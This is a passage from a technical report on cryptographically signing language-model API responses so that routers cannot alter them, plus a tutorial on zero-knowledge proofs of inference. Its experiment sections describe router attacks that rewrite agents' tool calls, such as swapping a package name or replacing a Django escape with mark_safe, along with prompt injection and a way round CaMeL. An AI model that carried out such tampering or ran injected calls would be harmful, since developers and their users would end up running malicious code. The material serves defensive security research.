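| `verified_prefix` | A checkpoint passed, and the stream is still arriving |
| `truncated_after_verified_prefix` | A checkpoint passed, but no usable final signature arrived |
| `truncated_without_terminal` | The stream ended without any valid signature |
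| `unattested_or_out_of_scope` | The response has no attestation that the client can apply |
| `request_mismatch` | The signed request differs from the one the client sent |
| `key_unavailable` | The client could not obtain the right public key |
| `tampered` | The signature, output or chain of receipts failed a check |

An agent should run a tool call only after `verified_complete`. The other results help people find the cause, but they can't always distinguish an attack from an accident. For example, a dropped connection and a deliberate cut both count as truncation. People will be most tempted to ignore `unattested_or_out_of_scope`, because it will be common as long as many services do not sign their responses. But the client also gets this result when a router has removed the signature.

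### Measurements from the prototype

Guan built a prototype with a gateway that checks signatures, two proxies that rewrite messages, and a simulated provider, all on one computer. The prototype passed all 60 automated tests, which covered cases including altered requests, tampered responses and streams that ended early. Guan then timed five kinds of successful exchange, 20 times each.

| Exchange | Median time to verify |
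|---|---|
| Single response | 0.495 ms |
| Single response, rewritten output | 0.710 ms |
| Stream with checkpoints | 0.843 ms |
| Rewritten request | 0.952 ms |
| Stream with rewritten output | 1.491 ms |

Models typically take seconds to answer, so users wouldn't notice a millisecond or two of checking. The streams took about 243 milliseconds in total, but 240 of those were pauses that Guan inserted.

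These figures give a good idea of the cryptography's overhead but little else, because the provider was a simple simulator and no messages crossed the internet. Nobody has yet published independent AEX software in other programming languages to test against Guan's. Such tests matter because two programs that canonicalise the same data differently would reject each other's valid signatures. Guan lists shared test data and a public verifier among future work.

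### Older standards for email and the web

Email also passes through several machines on its way to the reader. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes how the owner of a domain such as example.com can take responsibility for a message by signing it. The signer can be the author's organisation or a relay, so DKIM separates the signer's identity from the author's. AEX makes the same separation when a gateway signs for a provider.

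A sample signature in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017) shows how DKIM works. It includes the signing domain, a list of the signed headers (including sender, recipient, subject and date), and a hash of the body. The receiving server looks up the public key in the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names. But an email doesn't have to be a reply, so DKIM has no equivalent of the request hash. A genuine signed message stays valid when someone resends it.

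HTTP Message Signatures, the web standard edited by Backman and colleagues, comes closer to what model responses need. It lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web message and leave out those that intermediaries may have to change. A server can also sign parts of the request together with its response, which prevents splicing. A provider could build a good scheme from this standard for responses that arrive in one piece.

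| | DKIM | HTTP Message Signatures | AEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data | Chosen headers and body | Chosen parts of a web message | JSON request and response |
| Tied to a request | No | Optional | Always |
| Source of the public key | DNS | Left to the application | Issuer's website |
| Chunks of a model's stream | Not covered | No special treatment | Hash chain |
| Authorised rewriting | Tolerates some reformatting | Excludes changeable parts | Signed receipts |

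General web signatures work least well for streamed responses. The web standard signs a hash of the message body's bytes, but a provider can't hash a stream before the model has finished it. Routers may also repackage the same JSON chunks as different bytes. AEX instead hashes the JSON objects and covers their order and number, so a client can detect a missing chunk or an early end to the stream.

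### Key length and choice of algorithm

All of this assumes that an attacker can't forge signatures or work out the private key. RSA, an older algorithm that many systems still use, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, a test number 896 bits long. Many old RSA keys are 1,024 bits long, which is uncomfortably close to that size.

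An attacker may be able to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. The theory in *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* shows that someone who can obtain enough signatures on chosen numbers can forge others with less computing than factoring would take. Another group first did this for a 1,024-bit key in 2026, using 1,380 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*. In November, Google DeepMind's agents cut this to 391 core-years. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, estimates that factoring the same key would take 500,000 core-years or more.

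The DeepMind attack needs about four billion signatures on numbers that the attacker supplies, and the researchers tested it on a simulated signing device. Antipov points out that the attack fails if the signer hashes the message. A provider that signs responses does this, so a router could not use the attack even against a short RSA key. Providers still have no reason to choose a short key, since NIST, the US standards agency, has long ruled out 1,024-bit keys for new signatures, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

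Unlike RSA, Ed25519 does not depend on factoring, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. On 3 December 2026 NIST (2026) urged organisations to move faster to its post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand such machines. NIST had assessed new results from Anthropic, which slightly weaken the mathematics behind two encryption standards but pose no practical risk, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Switching to the new standards is less urgent for signed responses than for secret data. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in twenty years, but a forged tool call is useful only if the client still accepts the old key. Signed responses kept as evidence for decades do need a longer-lasting algorithm.

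### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the response is true or safe, and it provides no independent evidence of which model produced it. The signed response usually includes the model's name, but the provider wrote that name. If the name later proved false, the developer could show the signed response to a court or an auditor, whereas TLS alone would leave her with no signed record.

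Long hidden prompts may explain the inflated token counts that Wu and colleagues reported. If a router had inserted those prompts, a full request binding would have exposed the change, but it can't reveal instructions that the provider adds after receiving the request. AEX does help with the token counts, because its signature covers the provider's own figure for token use. A router can still send an inflated bill, but it can't alter that figure without invalidating the signature.

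The signature identifies a key, and the client has to assume that the right organisation controls that key and uses it honestly. Anyone who steals the key can sign as the provider, and a dishonest provider can change a package name in the response from `lodash` to `lodahs` before signing it.

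## Experiments with signed responses, and who offers them

Guan tested AEX only against a simulated provider. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues tested another signing scheme, sign-c, using five real models and new-api, an open-source router with more than 40,000 GitHub stars. They first measured what a malicious router could do to unsigned responses, then turned signing on.

### Signing only what the agent will run

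Sign-c signs a response's tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments. It also signs the finish reason, which records why the model stopped, because a router can change this field to make an agent repeat an action. It does not sign the explanation, the token counts or the model's name.

The signature covers four values:

```
b = ⟨ s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)) ⟩
```

Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request, and *c* is the part of the response that the agent will run. The function κ puts data into canonical form, and H hashes it. The session and turn numbers take the place of a nonce, since a response recorded on turn 3 fails the check on turn 4.

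A gateway beside the model signs each response. A small program on the developer's laptop, called a shim, checks the signature before the agent acts. The shim also signs each request for the gateway to check. The developer only has to send her agent's traffic through the shim, so neither the agent nor the model's interface needs to change. An optional layer encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway, except for the fields the router needs to read.

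Luo and colleagues sign only a small part of each response because honest routers often rewrite the rest. They compared several choices of what to sign, using 439 pairs of original and tampered responses. A signature over the raw bytes rejected honest responses if even one field moved. Adding the explanation to the signed part made the check reject every reformatted response. Signing less than the tool calls and finish reason let attacks through.

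This comparison is a weaker argument against AEX, because AEX's canonical form also ignores field order and spacing. But a canonical signature over the whole response still fails to verify if a router recalculates the token counts, adds a field or converts the response to another company's format. AEX requires a signed receipt for each such change, which many routers may never provide. Sign-c ignores changes outside the tool calls and finish reason.

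Leaving out the model's name could let a router switch between one provider's models undetected. Luo and colleagues expect a key mismatch to expose a router that switches models, but they also suggest that each provider needs only one key pair, so the keys would differ only if the other model came from another company. A router that replaced GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna could deliver a response with a valid OpenAI signature, unless the signed request included the model's name. The paper defines κ only in terms of tool calls and the finish reason, so it is unclear how much of a request κ keeps.

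Pinning works in one of two ways. If the shim can reach the provider directly, it downloads the key and the signing policy from the provider's website over TLS. If all traffic has to go through the router, the key and policy come packaged with the shim, much as browsers come with a list of sites to visit only over an encrypted connection. The shim then rejects any response whose signature the router has removed or forged. This fails if the router's operator also supplied the shim, because the operator could have put a different key in it.

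### What a router achieved without signatures

One attack involved a real bug in Django, a widely used Python web framework. The model's correct fix used `conditional_escape(value)`, which makes untrusted text harmless before it appears on a page. The router changed this to `mark_safe(value)`, which makes Django skip that step. The change lets attackers run their own code in visitors' browsers (cross-site scripting). Claude Code applied the altered fix and reported success after every unit test passed.

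Luo and colleagues call this outcome "False-Green Verification", because the tests check whether the code works but miss the security hole. Their router could also have the same model rewrite the explanation to match the altered code. This makes the tampering harder to detect with statistical checks such as Model Equality Testing, which compares a service's outputs with a reference model's.

Three of the five models were closed: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1, have weights that anyone can download. All five now have successors, but a better model would not help, since the router acts after the model has finished. Each model attempted 12 Django bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, for a total of 60 cases, as well as 100 programming exercises from APPS. A security check hidden from the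 agent tested whether the finished code was safe.

For comparison, they tried prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the material the model reads and hopes that the model obeys.

| Measure | No attack | Prompt injection | Router alters the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django: hidden security check defeated | 10.5% | 21.6% | 69.0% |
| Django: public tests passed | 58.1% | 47.7% | 51.7% |
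| APPS: security check defeated, among solutions that passed the public tests | 0% | 16.6% | 99.7% |
| APPS: public tests passed | 65.4% | 50.6% | 62.4% |

Luo and colleagues describe the 69.0% figure as the share of cases where the attack defeated the security check "with public tests still passing", but only 51.7% of the attacked patches passed those tests. The share that did both must therefore lie between 20.7% and 51.7%. They also left out six of the 18 Django bugs because these offered no reliable way to insert a flaw, so a router would probably succeed less often on bugs in general.

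The APPS result is clearer. Nearly every altered solution that looked correct was insecure.

The attack also worked outside programming. On the Agent Security Bench, whose agents work in ten fields, the router redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. The researchers caution that the comparison is uneven, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, and the router attack doesn't depend on that.

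### Results with signing turned on

Sign-c rejected every tampered response, including 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django patches, which the researchers replayed across all five models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, the attack's success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 74.6% to zero.

No other defence was nearly as effective. The best detector of suspicious content caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the Django patches. CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data, initially limited the attack's success rate to about 14.5% on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 37.9% of its tasks with CaMeL in place. The researchers raised the attack's success rate to 50.1% by placing the malicious action inside the Python code that CaMeL runs. The tested version of sign-c would not catch that attack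 either, because the code is in the response body rather than a tool call. Luo and colleagues say sign-c would need an extension for such agents.

In 694 clean AgentDojo responses, sign-c raised no false alarms. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, while the model took almost 18 seconds. Signing and checking took about 2.55 of the 2.97 milliseconds, and the optional encryption took the rest.

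### How far the perfect scores carry over

A perfect rejection rate is mathematically expected when the client checks correctly and the key is safe. The experiment adds evidence that the software works, but Luo and colleagues wrote the attacks and ran the signing gateway themselves. They point out that a provider would do the same calculations. A provider would also have to protect the key across a large fleet of servers, which the experiment did not test.

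The false alarm rate is less certain. If the responses were independent, zero errors in 694 would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 230. At that rate, an agent that made 50 calls per task would get a false alarm in roughly one task out of five, which developers would not tolerate for long.

The test with 694 responses also covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, on one router program. The researchers did not test how routers reassemble streamed responses or convert responses between providers' formats. Most coding agents stream responses, and format conversion is one of the main reasons to use a router, so these gaps affect much of the traffic that sign-c is meant to protect.

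Streaming also complicates the researchers' proposed standard, in which providers put the signature in a response header called `X-Model-Signature`. A header is sent before the body, so the signature of a streamed response would have to go elsewhere.

Because sign-c does not sign prose, it offers little to someone who asks a medical question and reads the answer. Unsigned prose can also affect an agent, because agents usually send earlier parts of the conversation back to the model with each request. A router could add "next I should install `lodahs`" to the explanation on one turn, and the sentence would go back to the model on the next turn as part of its own earlier output. If the model then generated a tool call to install `lodahs`, the provider would sign it. The optional encryption would prevent this by stopping the router from changing the message body.

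### What coding agents run when a router interferes

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026, examines what happens after an altered response reaches the agent. The researchers recorded normal runs on three software tasks, then replayed the responses to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with one malicious tool call inserted at a random turn. Replaying the same responses meant any difference came from the inserted call rather than the model's usual variation.

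They wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 each to run harmful code, introduce bugs, steal private data and tamper with dependencies. Testing each call on three tasks gave 1,200 runs per setting. The simplest attack replaced the whole response. More careful versions added the call to the genuine response, rewrote the explanation to fit the call, or had the model generate a new response around it.

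The agents' built-in safeguards blocked none of the calls, even in Claude Code's plan mode, which is supposed to be read-only. The researchers explain that plan mode enforces this rule through the prompt, so it does not stop a tool call that the router adds afterwards. Automatic reviews also failed, because the review requests passed through the same router.

The researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person has to approve many actions. The figure of zero therefore applies to automatic safeguards, not to an attentive user. The 1,200 runs also covered only three tasks, so they are much less varied than one might expect from so many runs.

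A user who looked only at the finished work might notice little difference. In a test of Claude Code with four models, the attack lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. One allowed only approved domains and packages. The other used a second model to review each call, over a direct connection to the provider that the router could not interfere with.

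| Defence | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | 0% | Not applicable |
| Approved domains and packages | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by a second model | 39–64% | 9–53% |

Liu and colleagues' policy gate, which works much like the first of these defences, had blocked every command in their own tests. The July result is a better guide to mixed attacks, because many harmful actions, such as a router inserting a bug into a file, involve no new domain or package.

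The researchers did not test signatures, but they conclude that providers need to guarantee the integrity of their output. All their attacks added or replaced a tool call, which a scheme like sign-c would detect.

### Services and software that already sign

EigenLabs signs every response from its inference service, EigenAI. According to the company's *Verify Signature*, the signature covers a network number, the model's name, and the text of the prompt and answer. Clients check the signature against a published address, which they can pin. The list of signed items doesn't mention tool calls, and there is no nonce.

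The four items are also joined without separators, which leaves a serious gap. Suppose the developer asks, "Which package should I add?" A router adds "Use lodahs." to the end of her question, and EigenLabs signs the longer question with the model's answer. The router then moves the added words to the start of the answer:

```
Signed:   1 ‖ model ‖ [question + "Use lodahs."] ‖ [answer]
Checked:  1 ‖ model ‖ [question] ‖ ["Use lodahs." + answer]
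```

Both lines produce the same string, so the signature verifies. The router has put words of its choice into a signed answer without breaking any cryptography. Hashing the question and answer separately, as AEX does, prevents this.

*llm_sign*, a small Python package at version 0.1.1, signs each request and response with the key that the provider already uses for its website's TLS certificate, so providers do not need a new system for distributing keys. But anyone who steals the website's key can also forge model responses.

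Routers also have valid certificates for their own addresses, so the client must check that the certificate names the provider. The package is meant to match the name against an expected host, but the shortest example in its documentation passes the verifier the response without a host name. The package's integration with vLLM, popular software for running models, signs only non-streamed responses. The package also has a mode that accepts unsigned responses, which a router could exploit by deleting the signature.

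### Draft standards

*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposed a standard modelled on email authentication. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lists the draft as an individual submission, which anyone can make. The listing shows no sign that the IETF has taken it up. A renamed version dated 7 August 2026 has replaced it and will expire in February 2027 unless Flores updates it.

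*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) describes a signature that covers the exact bytes of a response, the model's name, the time, a hash of the request and a random value from the client. A public register would list each provider's keys and record whether the provider signs every response. If a provider does, a client can treat a missing signature as an attack. The provider would also publish a hash of its keys in DNS, so someone who took over the register could not add a false key unnoticed.

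Flores lets routers pass on signed responses, and argues that banning this would make model substitution harder to detect. If a customer asks for an expensive model and the router uses a cheap one, the router must either pass on a signature identifying the cheap model or deliver no signature. Either outcome would expose a switch between two models from the same provider, which sign-c might miss.

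The draft's two formats for streamed responses cover only the text addressed to the user, not tool calls, which is a large gap for coding agents. A router could change `lodash` to `lodahs` in a streamed tool call and the signature would still verify. Providers would have to define another format to prevent this. When a response arrives in one piece, the signature covers the entire body, including tool calls, but even an honest router invalidates the signature if it reorders the fields.

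Flores has written open-source software that checks these signatures, along with a mock provider to test it. No working register exists yet. A patent disclosure published by the IETF (2026) names Flores as the patent holder or applicant for technology related to the draft, so companies would probably want to settle licence terms before adopting it.

There are several competing drafts. Rotzin's *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026) reports that the AFiR system was already using signed tool calls in production in June 2026. Sharif proposes signing both model weights and individual outputs, while Tsyrulnikov ties signed receipts to protected hardware. A router or agent developer has no obvious reason yet to choose one over the others.

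### Whether the large providers sign tool calls

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. As of early December 2026, this is not literally true of every provider, because EigenLabs signs its responses. It still appears to hold for the largest providers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have announced signatures that clients can use to check tool calls.

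Some of their services do use signatures for other purposes. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic signed the blocks containing a model's extended reasoning but not its text or tool calls, and that OpenAI did not sign responses at all. Airia sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its account matches that of Liu and colleagues.

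Gemini 3 attaches a "thought signature" to every response containing a tool call, according to Google's *Thought signatures*. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes it as an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning, which the client has to send back with its next request. Google then checks it, but the developer can't use it to tell whether a router changed the tool call, so the name is misleading in this context.

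Thought signatures nevertheless show how software between a model and its user can mishandle signatures. Helix (2026), a company whose software passes requests to models, found that they broke proxies built for OpenAI's message format. The first tool call worked, but the next request failed with an unexplained error. Helix had to store the signatures itself and restore them later. If routers lost a new signature field in the same way, clients with pinned keys would reject the responses, even though nobody had tampered with them.

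The closest thing to an announcement of signed responses came in November, when Anthropic open-sourced FlashProve, a prototype for zero-knowledge proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for clients to verify which model answered, but this is not the same as signing ordinary responses.

### Who gains from signing

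In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that relays could not alter them. In another thread, *Feature request*, a user wanted signatures to prove to strangers that OpenAI had produced a particular answer. Two threads are weak evidence of demand, but the second drew some useful objections.

One reply pointed out that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some operated by other companies, and that a key stored on all of them would not stay secret. The original poster suggested a separate, better-protected service that signs responses after the model produces them. This would protect the key, but an intruder on a model server could still send false responses to be signed, so the provider would also need to control what the service accepts.

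The same reply asked why signing would make OpenAI more money than not signing. TLS already protects the whole connection for customers who connect directly to a provider, so signing would mainly benefit those who use routers. Some routers resell access in countries where the provider does not offer its service, and providers have little reason to make those routes safer. But providers do lose money and reputation when a router sells a cheap model under an expensive model's name.

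A provider's lawyers may not want customers to have signed evidence of what the provider sent them. But if a router adds malicious code to a response, the provider can point out that the altered version lacks a valid signature, a defence that is convincing only if the provider signs every response.

Customers currently have no easy way to tell honest routers from dishonest ones. Signatures could help honest routers show the difference, but they would have to pass the signatures on intact and give up some freedom to rewrite responses. Routers that profit from substituting models or altering code have strong reason to resist signatures.

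*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from these conflicting interests. It combines existing cryptographic methods in stages, each designed to benefit its adopters immediately. The researchers built a proof of concept compatible with LiteLLM and report better privacy for users with "acceptable overhead". Privacy is a sensible first benefit because users can value it even before large providers begin signing responses.

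Luo and colleagues argue that a single provider or user could adopt sign-c alone. A provider could do so, and its customers could start checking signatures straight away. A user can install the shim, but it can't verify anything until the provider signs its responses. Even then, a user who depends on a cheap router that strips signatures would have to pay more elsewhere or turn the check off.

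## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A client who receives a signed response must still trust the provider's claim about which model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the client check that claim mathematically.

### The statement the provider proves

Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, write the claim as y = f(x, w). Here f is the published design of the model, x is the request, w is the secret weights and y is the output. Adding c, the provider's published commitment to w, gives the full statement:

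```
The provider knows weights w such that
    Commit(w) = c   and   f(x, w) = y
```

The client already has c, x, y and f. For the developer with the broken build, x is her prompt and y is the response containing `npm install lodash`.

A proof system for this statement needs three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, a provider that follows the protocol can always produce a proof that passes.
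- *Soundness*: a false statement passes only with a negligible probability, ε.
- *Zero knowledge*: the client learns nothing about w from the proof, except that the statement is true.

Cryptographers define the last property with a simulator, a program that receives only c, x and y and produces fake proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. Because the simulator doesn't have the weights, a client can't learn anything about them from real proofs that it couldn't already work out from c, x and y.

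The statement has to say that the provider "knows" the weights, because a proof that matching weights merely exist would give very little assurance. The commitment c is far shorter than the weights, so countless other sets of weights match it, although nobody can find one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) requires knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can make passing proofs must hold the data that the statement describes.

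Some systems have only the first two properties. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover whose proofs each reveal a small sample of the encoded weights. A client could recover all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. Solberg designed Sable for models with public weights, where this does no harm. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights.

Solberg's statement also covers details missing from the short version, such as the rule for choosing each token, a nonce from the client and the conditions under which a response may end. Without a stopping rule, a provider could shorten `npm install lodash` to `npm install` and truthfully prove that the model had generated those words.

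### A random check of a matrix product

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose A holds the data entering a layer, B holds the layer's weights, and the provider claims that their product is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The client could recompute every entry of C. The top left one is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. A cheaper method is to pick a random vector r, here (3, 5), and multiply both sides by it:

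```
Br    = (5×3 + 6×5,    7×3 + 8×5)    = (45, 61)
A(Br) = (1×45 + 2×61,  3×45 + 4×61)  = (167, 379)
Cr    = (19×3 + 22×5,  43×3 + 50×5)  = (167, 379)
```

The two results agree. If the provider changes the 50 in C to 51, the second entry of Cr becomes 384 and the check fails.

The client saves no work with matrices this small, but the saving grows with their size. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². If n is 5,120, the width of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary way takes 134 billion multiplications and the check takes 79 million.

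The provider must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (3, 5), it could change the bottom row of C to 48 and 47. Both numbers are wrong, but 48×3 + 47×5 is also 379. If r is random and the provider learns it only afterwards, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, where p is the number of values each entry of r can take.

Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime number p, where counting returns to zero at p, as on a clock. Addition, multiplication and division in the field need no rounding. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433.

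*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a similar random check in a provable version of the DeepSeek-V3 model. For each matrix product, the input must equal the previous step's output, the multiplication must be correct, and the weights must match the commitment. Without the first and third conditions, a provider could multiply correctly but use the wrong data or weights.

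The check still requires the client to have B, which is secret and may contain billions of numbers.

### The sum-check protocol

With the sum-check protocol, the client needs only one value calculated from the weights, and the provider can prove that value from its commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the protocol checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so the matrices above need only one.

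First, the client and provider treat each matrix as if it had extra rows and columns. Number the rows of A as 0 and 1. Row 0 is (1, 2) and row 1 is (3, 4), so each step adds 2 to both entries and "row 3" would be (7, 8). In the same way, "column 5" of B would be (10, 12). The client picks the 3 and the 5 at random. If C is correct, its own extension at row 3 and column 5 must equal the product of the other two:

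```
7×10 + 8×12 = 166
```

The extension of C there is indeed 166. If the provider had changed 50 to 51, it would be 181.

The provider now has to show that the two terms add up to 166. It treats the position in the sum, k, as a variable too. The line through 7 and 8 is 7 + k, and the line through 10 and 12 is 10 + 2k, which gives:

```
g(k) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k²
g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166
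```

The provider sends the client the coefficients of g, which are 70, 24 and 2. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) is 166, picks a random k, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 198. The provider replies that at 4 the line from A has the value 11 and the line from B has the value 18. Their product is 198, which matches g(4).

The 18 is the extension of the weight matrix at row 4 and column 5. To prove it, the provider opens its commitment at that point. The 11 comes from the layer's input, so the provider still has to prove it from the previous layer.

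A provider claiming the false total of 181 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 70 + 39k + 2k². Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random k misses the false total with probability at most 2/p. At k = 4, the false polynomial gives 258, but the true values multiply to 198.

A sum of 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 8,192 (2¹³), takes 13 rounds, and each round halves the number of terms left. The probability of missing a lie across all rounds is at most 26/p, or about one in 82 million with Solberg's prime. That is too high if a provider can keep trying, so Solberg draws these random values from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

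The number 18 combines all the weights in the matrix. To prove it, the provider needs a polynomial commitment to the weights, which supports proofs of such combinations, unlike an ordinary hash. Sable and FlashProve both build their commitments from hashes and an error-correcting code. The code spreads the weights over a longer list of numbers, so that changing one weight alters a large part of the list, and the client checks the list at random positions.

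### From one product to a whole transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which the software uses to choose the next token.

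Sum-check handles the matrix products in both steps. The functions between them need exponentials, square roots or division with rounding, which are hard to express with the addition and multiplication that a proof system handles directly.

| Part of the model | What it does | How the provider proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Combine the data with weights, and tokens with each other | Sum-check |
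| Softmax | Turns scores into positive shares that add up to one | Table of exponentials, plus a check on the division |
| Normalisation | Rescales each list of numbers to a standard size | Table, or a check on a supplied square root |
| Activation function | Applies a fixed curve to each number | Table of inputs and outputs |

A lookup table lists every permitted input together with its output. The provider shows that every pair it used appears in the table. To do this efficiently, Solberg uses a method called LogUp, which first squashes each pair into a single number with a random multiplier and then compares two sums:

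```
Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ)  =  Σ m(v)/(Z − v)
```

The left side has one term for each lookup aᵢ. The right side has one for each table entry v, where m(v) is the number of times the provider used that entry. Z is random. If the lookups are 2, 2 and 5, both sides equal 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5). If the provider uses 7, which is not in the table, the left side includes 1/(Z − 7), and no choice of counts on the right can produce that term.

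This fails when there are too many lookups. In arithmetic modulo p, exactly p copies of the same false value add up to zero, so they go undetected. Running one 16,384-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times more than p, so Solberg divides them into groups of fewer than p.

Exponentials can require very large tables. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents proofs about training, splits each exponent into digits. Since e⁵⁷ equals e⁵⁰ × e⁷, two small tables and a multiplication can replace one large table.

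The provider can supply a square root and prove that it is right. If it gives 7 as the square root of 50, rounded down, the proof only needs to show that 7² ≤ 50 < 8². Wang uses this inequality for normalisation. Qu and colleagues call a supplied answer "advice" and also use it for division.

The proof then links the layers, starting from the output. Sum-check on the last layer leaves a claim about the data that entered it, like the 11 in the example. That data is the previous layer's output, so the provider proves the claim with another sum-check. It repeats this layer by layer back to the prompt, which the client knows. This is the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

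*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) cuts the chain into pieces so that different processors can prove them at the same time. The pieces on either side of a cut use the same commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a provider can't finish one piece with one set of numbers and begin the next with another.

### Removing the back-and-forth

In the examples so far, the client has chosen random values and waited for replies. One of Solberg's proofs uses about a million such values, and few clients would want to exchange a million messages. Nobody else would be convinced by a record of the exchange either, because the client and provider could have agreed on the values in advance.

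The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the exchange. The provider hashes the statement and everything it would have sent so far, and uses the result as the next random value. The provider can then write the proof alone, and anyone can check it later by recomputing the hashes. In the matrix example, changing the bottom row of C to 48 and 47 would change the hash, so r would no longer be (3, 5). The hash has to include everything the provider can choose, or the provider could adjust whatever was left out after seeing the random value.

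A dishonest provider can still try many false versions in private, looking for one whose hash happens to let it pass. With Q attempts, its chance of success is at most about Qε. Solberg calculates ε as 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would have at most about a one in nine trillion chance of success.

### Why proving costs more than running the model

Sanjaya and colleagues used Qu and colleagues' prover on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens. Running the model on the same machine took less than a tenth of a second. Newer provers have reduced the difference, but proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Xia and colleagues attribute the extra computation to four causes.

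First, AI chips are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proof systems use field elements of 31 to 256 bits. A chip has to build each multiplication of 256-bit numbers out of many smaller ones.

A proof also has to cover all the intermediate values, most of which a model normally discards as soon as it has used them. For the sequence of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers, nearly 20 times the number of weights in Qwen2.5-32B.

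The provider then has to encode and hash all these numbers to commit to them. The numbers don't fit in a GPU's memory, so the provider also spends time moving data. Solberg's prover goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recalculates intermediate values when that is easier than storing them.

The client does much less work than the provider, because in each round of sum-check it checks one short polynomial while the provider processes all the remaining terms.

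### Rounding and overflow

Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, 257 rounds to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the software and how many requests the chip processes together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores from run to run.

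If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token may then change too. Solberg concludes that a proof needs a precisely defined integer calculation instead.

Quantisation turns the model's numbers into integers. Qu and colleagues use the formula x = S(q − z), where x is the original number, q is the integer, S is a scale and z is an offset. With S = 0.1 and z = 0, 0.73 becomes 7, which stands for 0.7. After each multiplication, the provider has to rescale and round the result, then prove that it rounded correctly. These rounding proofs became a bottleneck, so Qu and colleagues combined neighbouring rounding steps to reduce the number of proofs.

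Integers cause a different problem if they grow too large for the field. If p were 97 and the correct result of a calculation were 100, a dishonest provider could use 3 in the next step, because 100 and 3 are the same number in the field. Solberg therefore limits the size of every intermediate value. The margin is narrow, because a single sum in one of the model's layers can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of the actual p.

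### Random choices in the output

Many services choose each token partly at random, which a dishonest provider can also exploit. Suppose the model recommends an outdated, insecure package once in a thousand attempts. The provider could rerun the model until it made that recommendation, then give a valid proof that the committed model had produced the answer.

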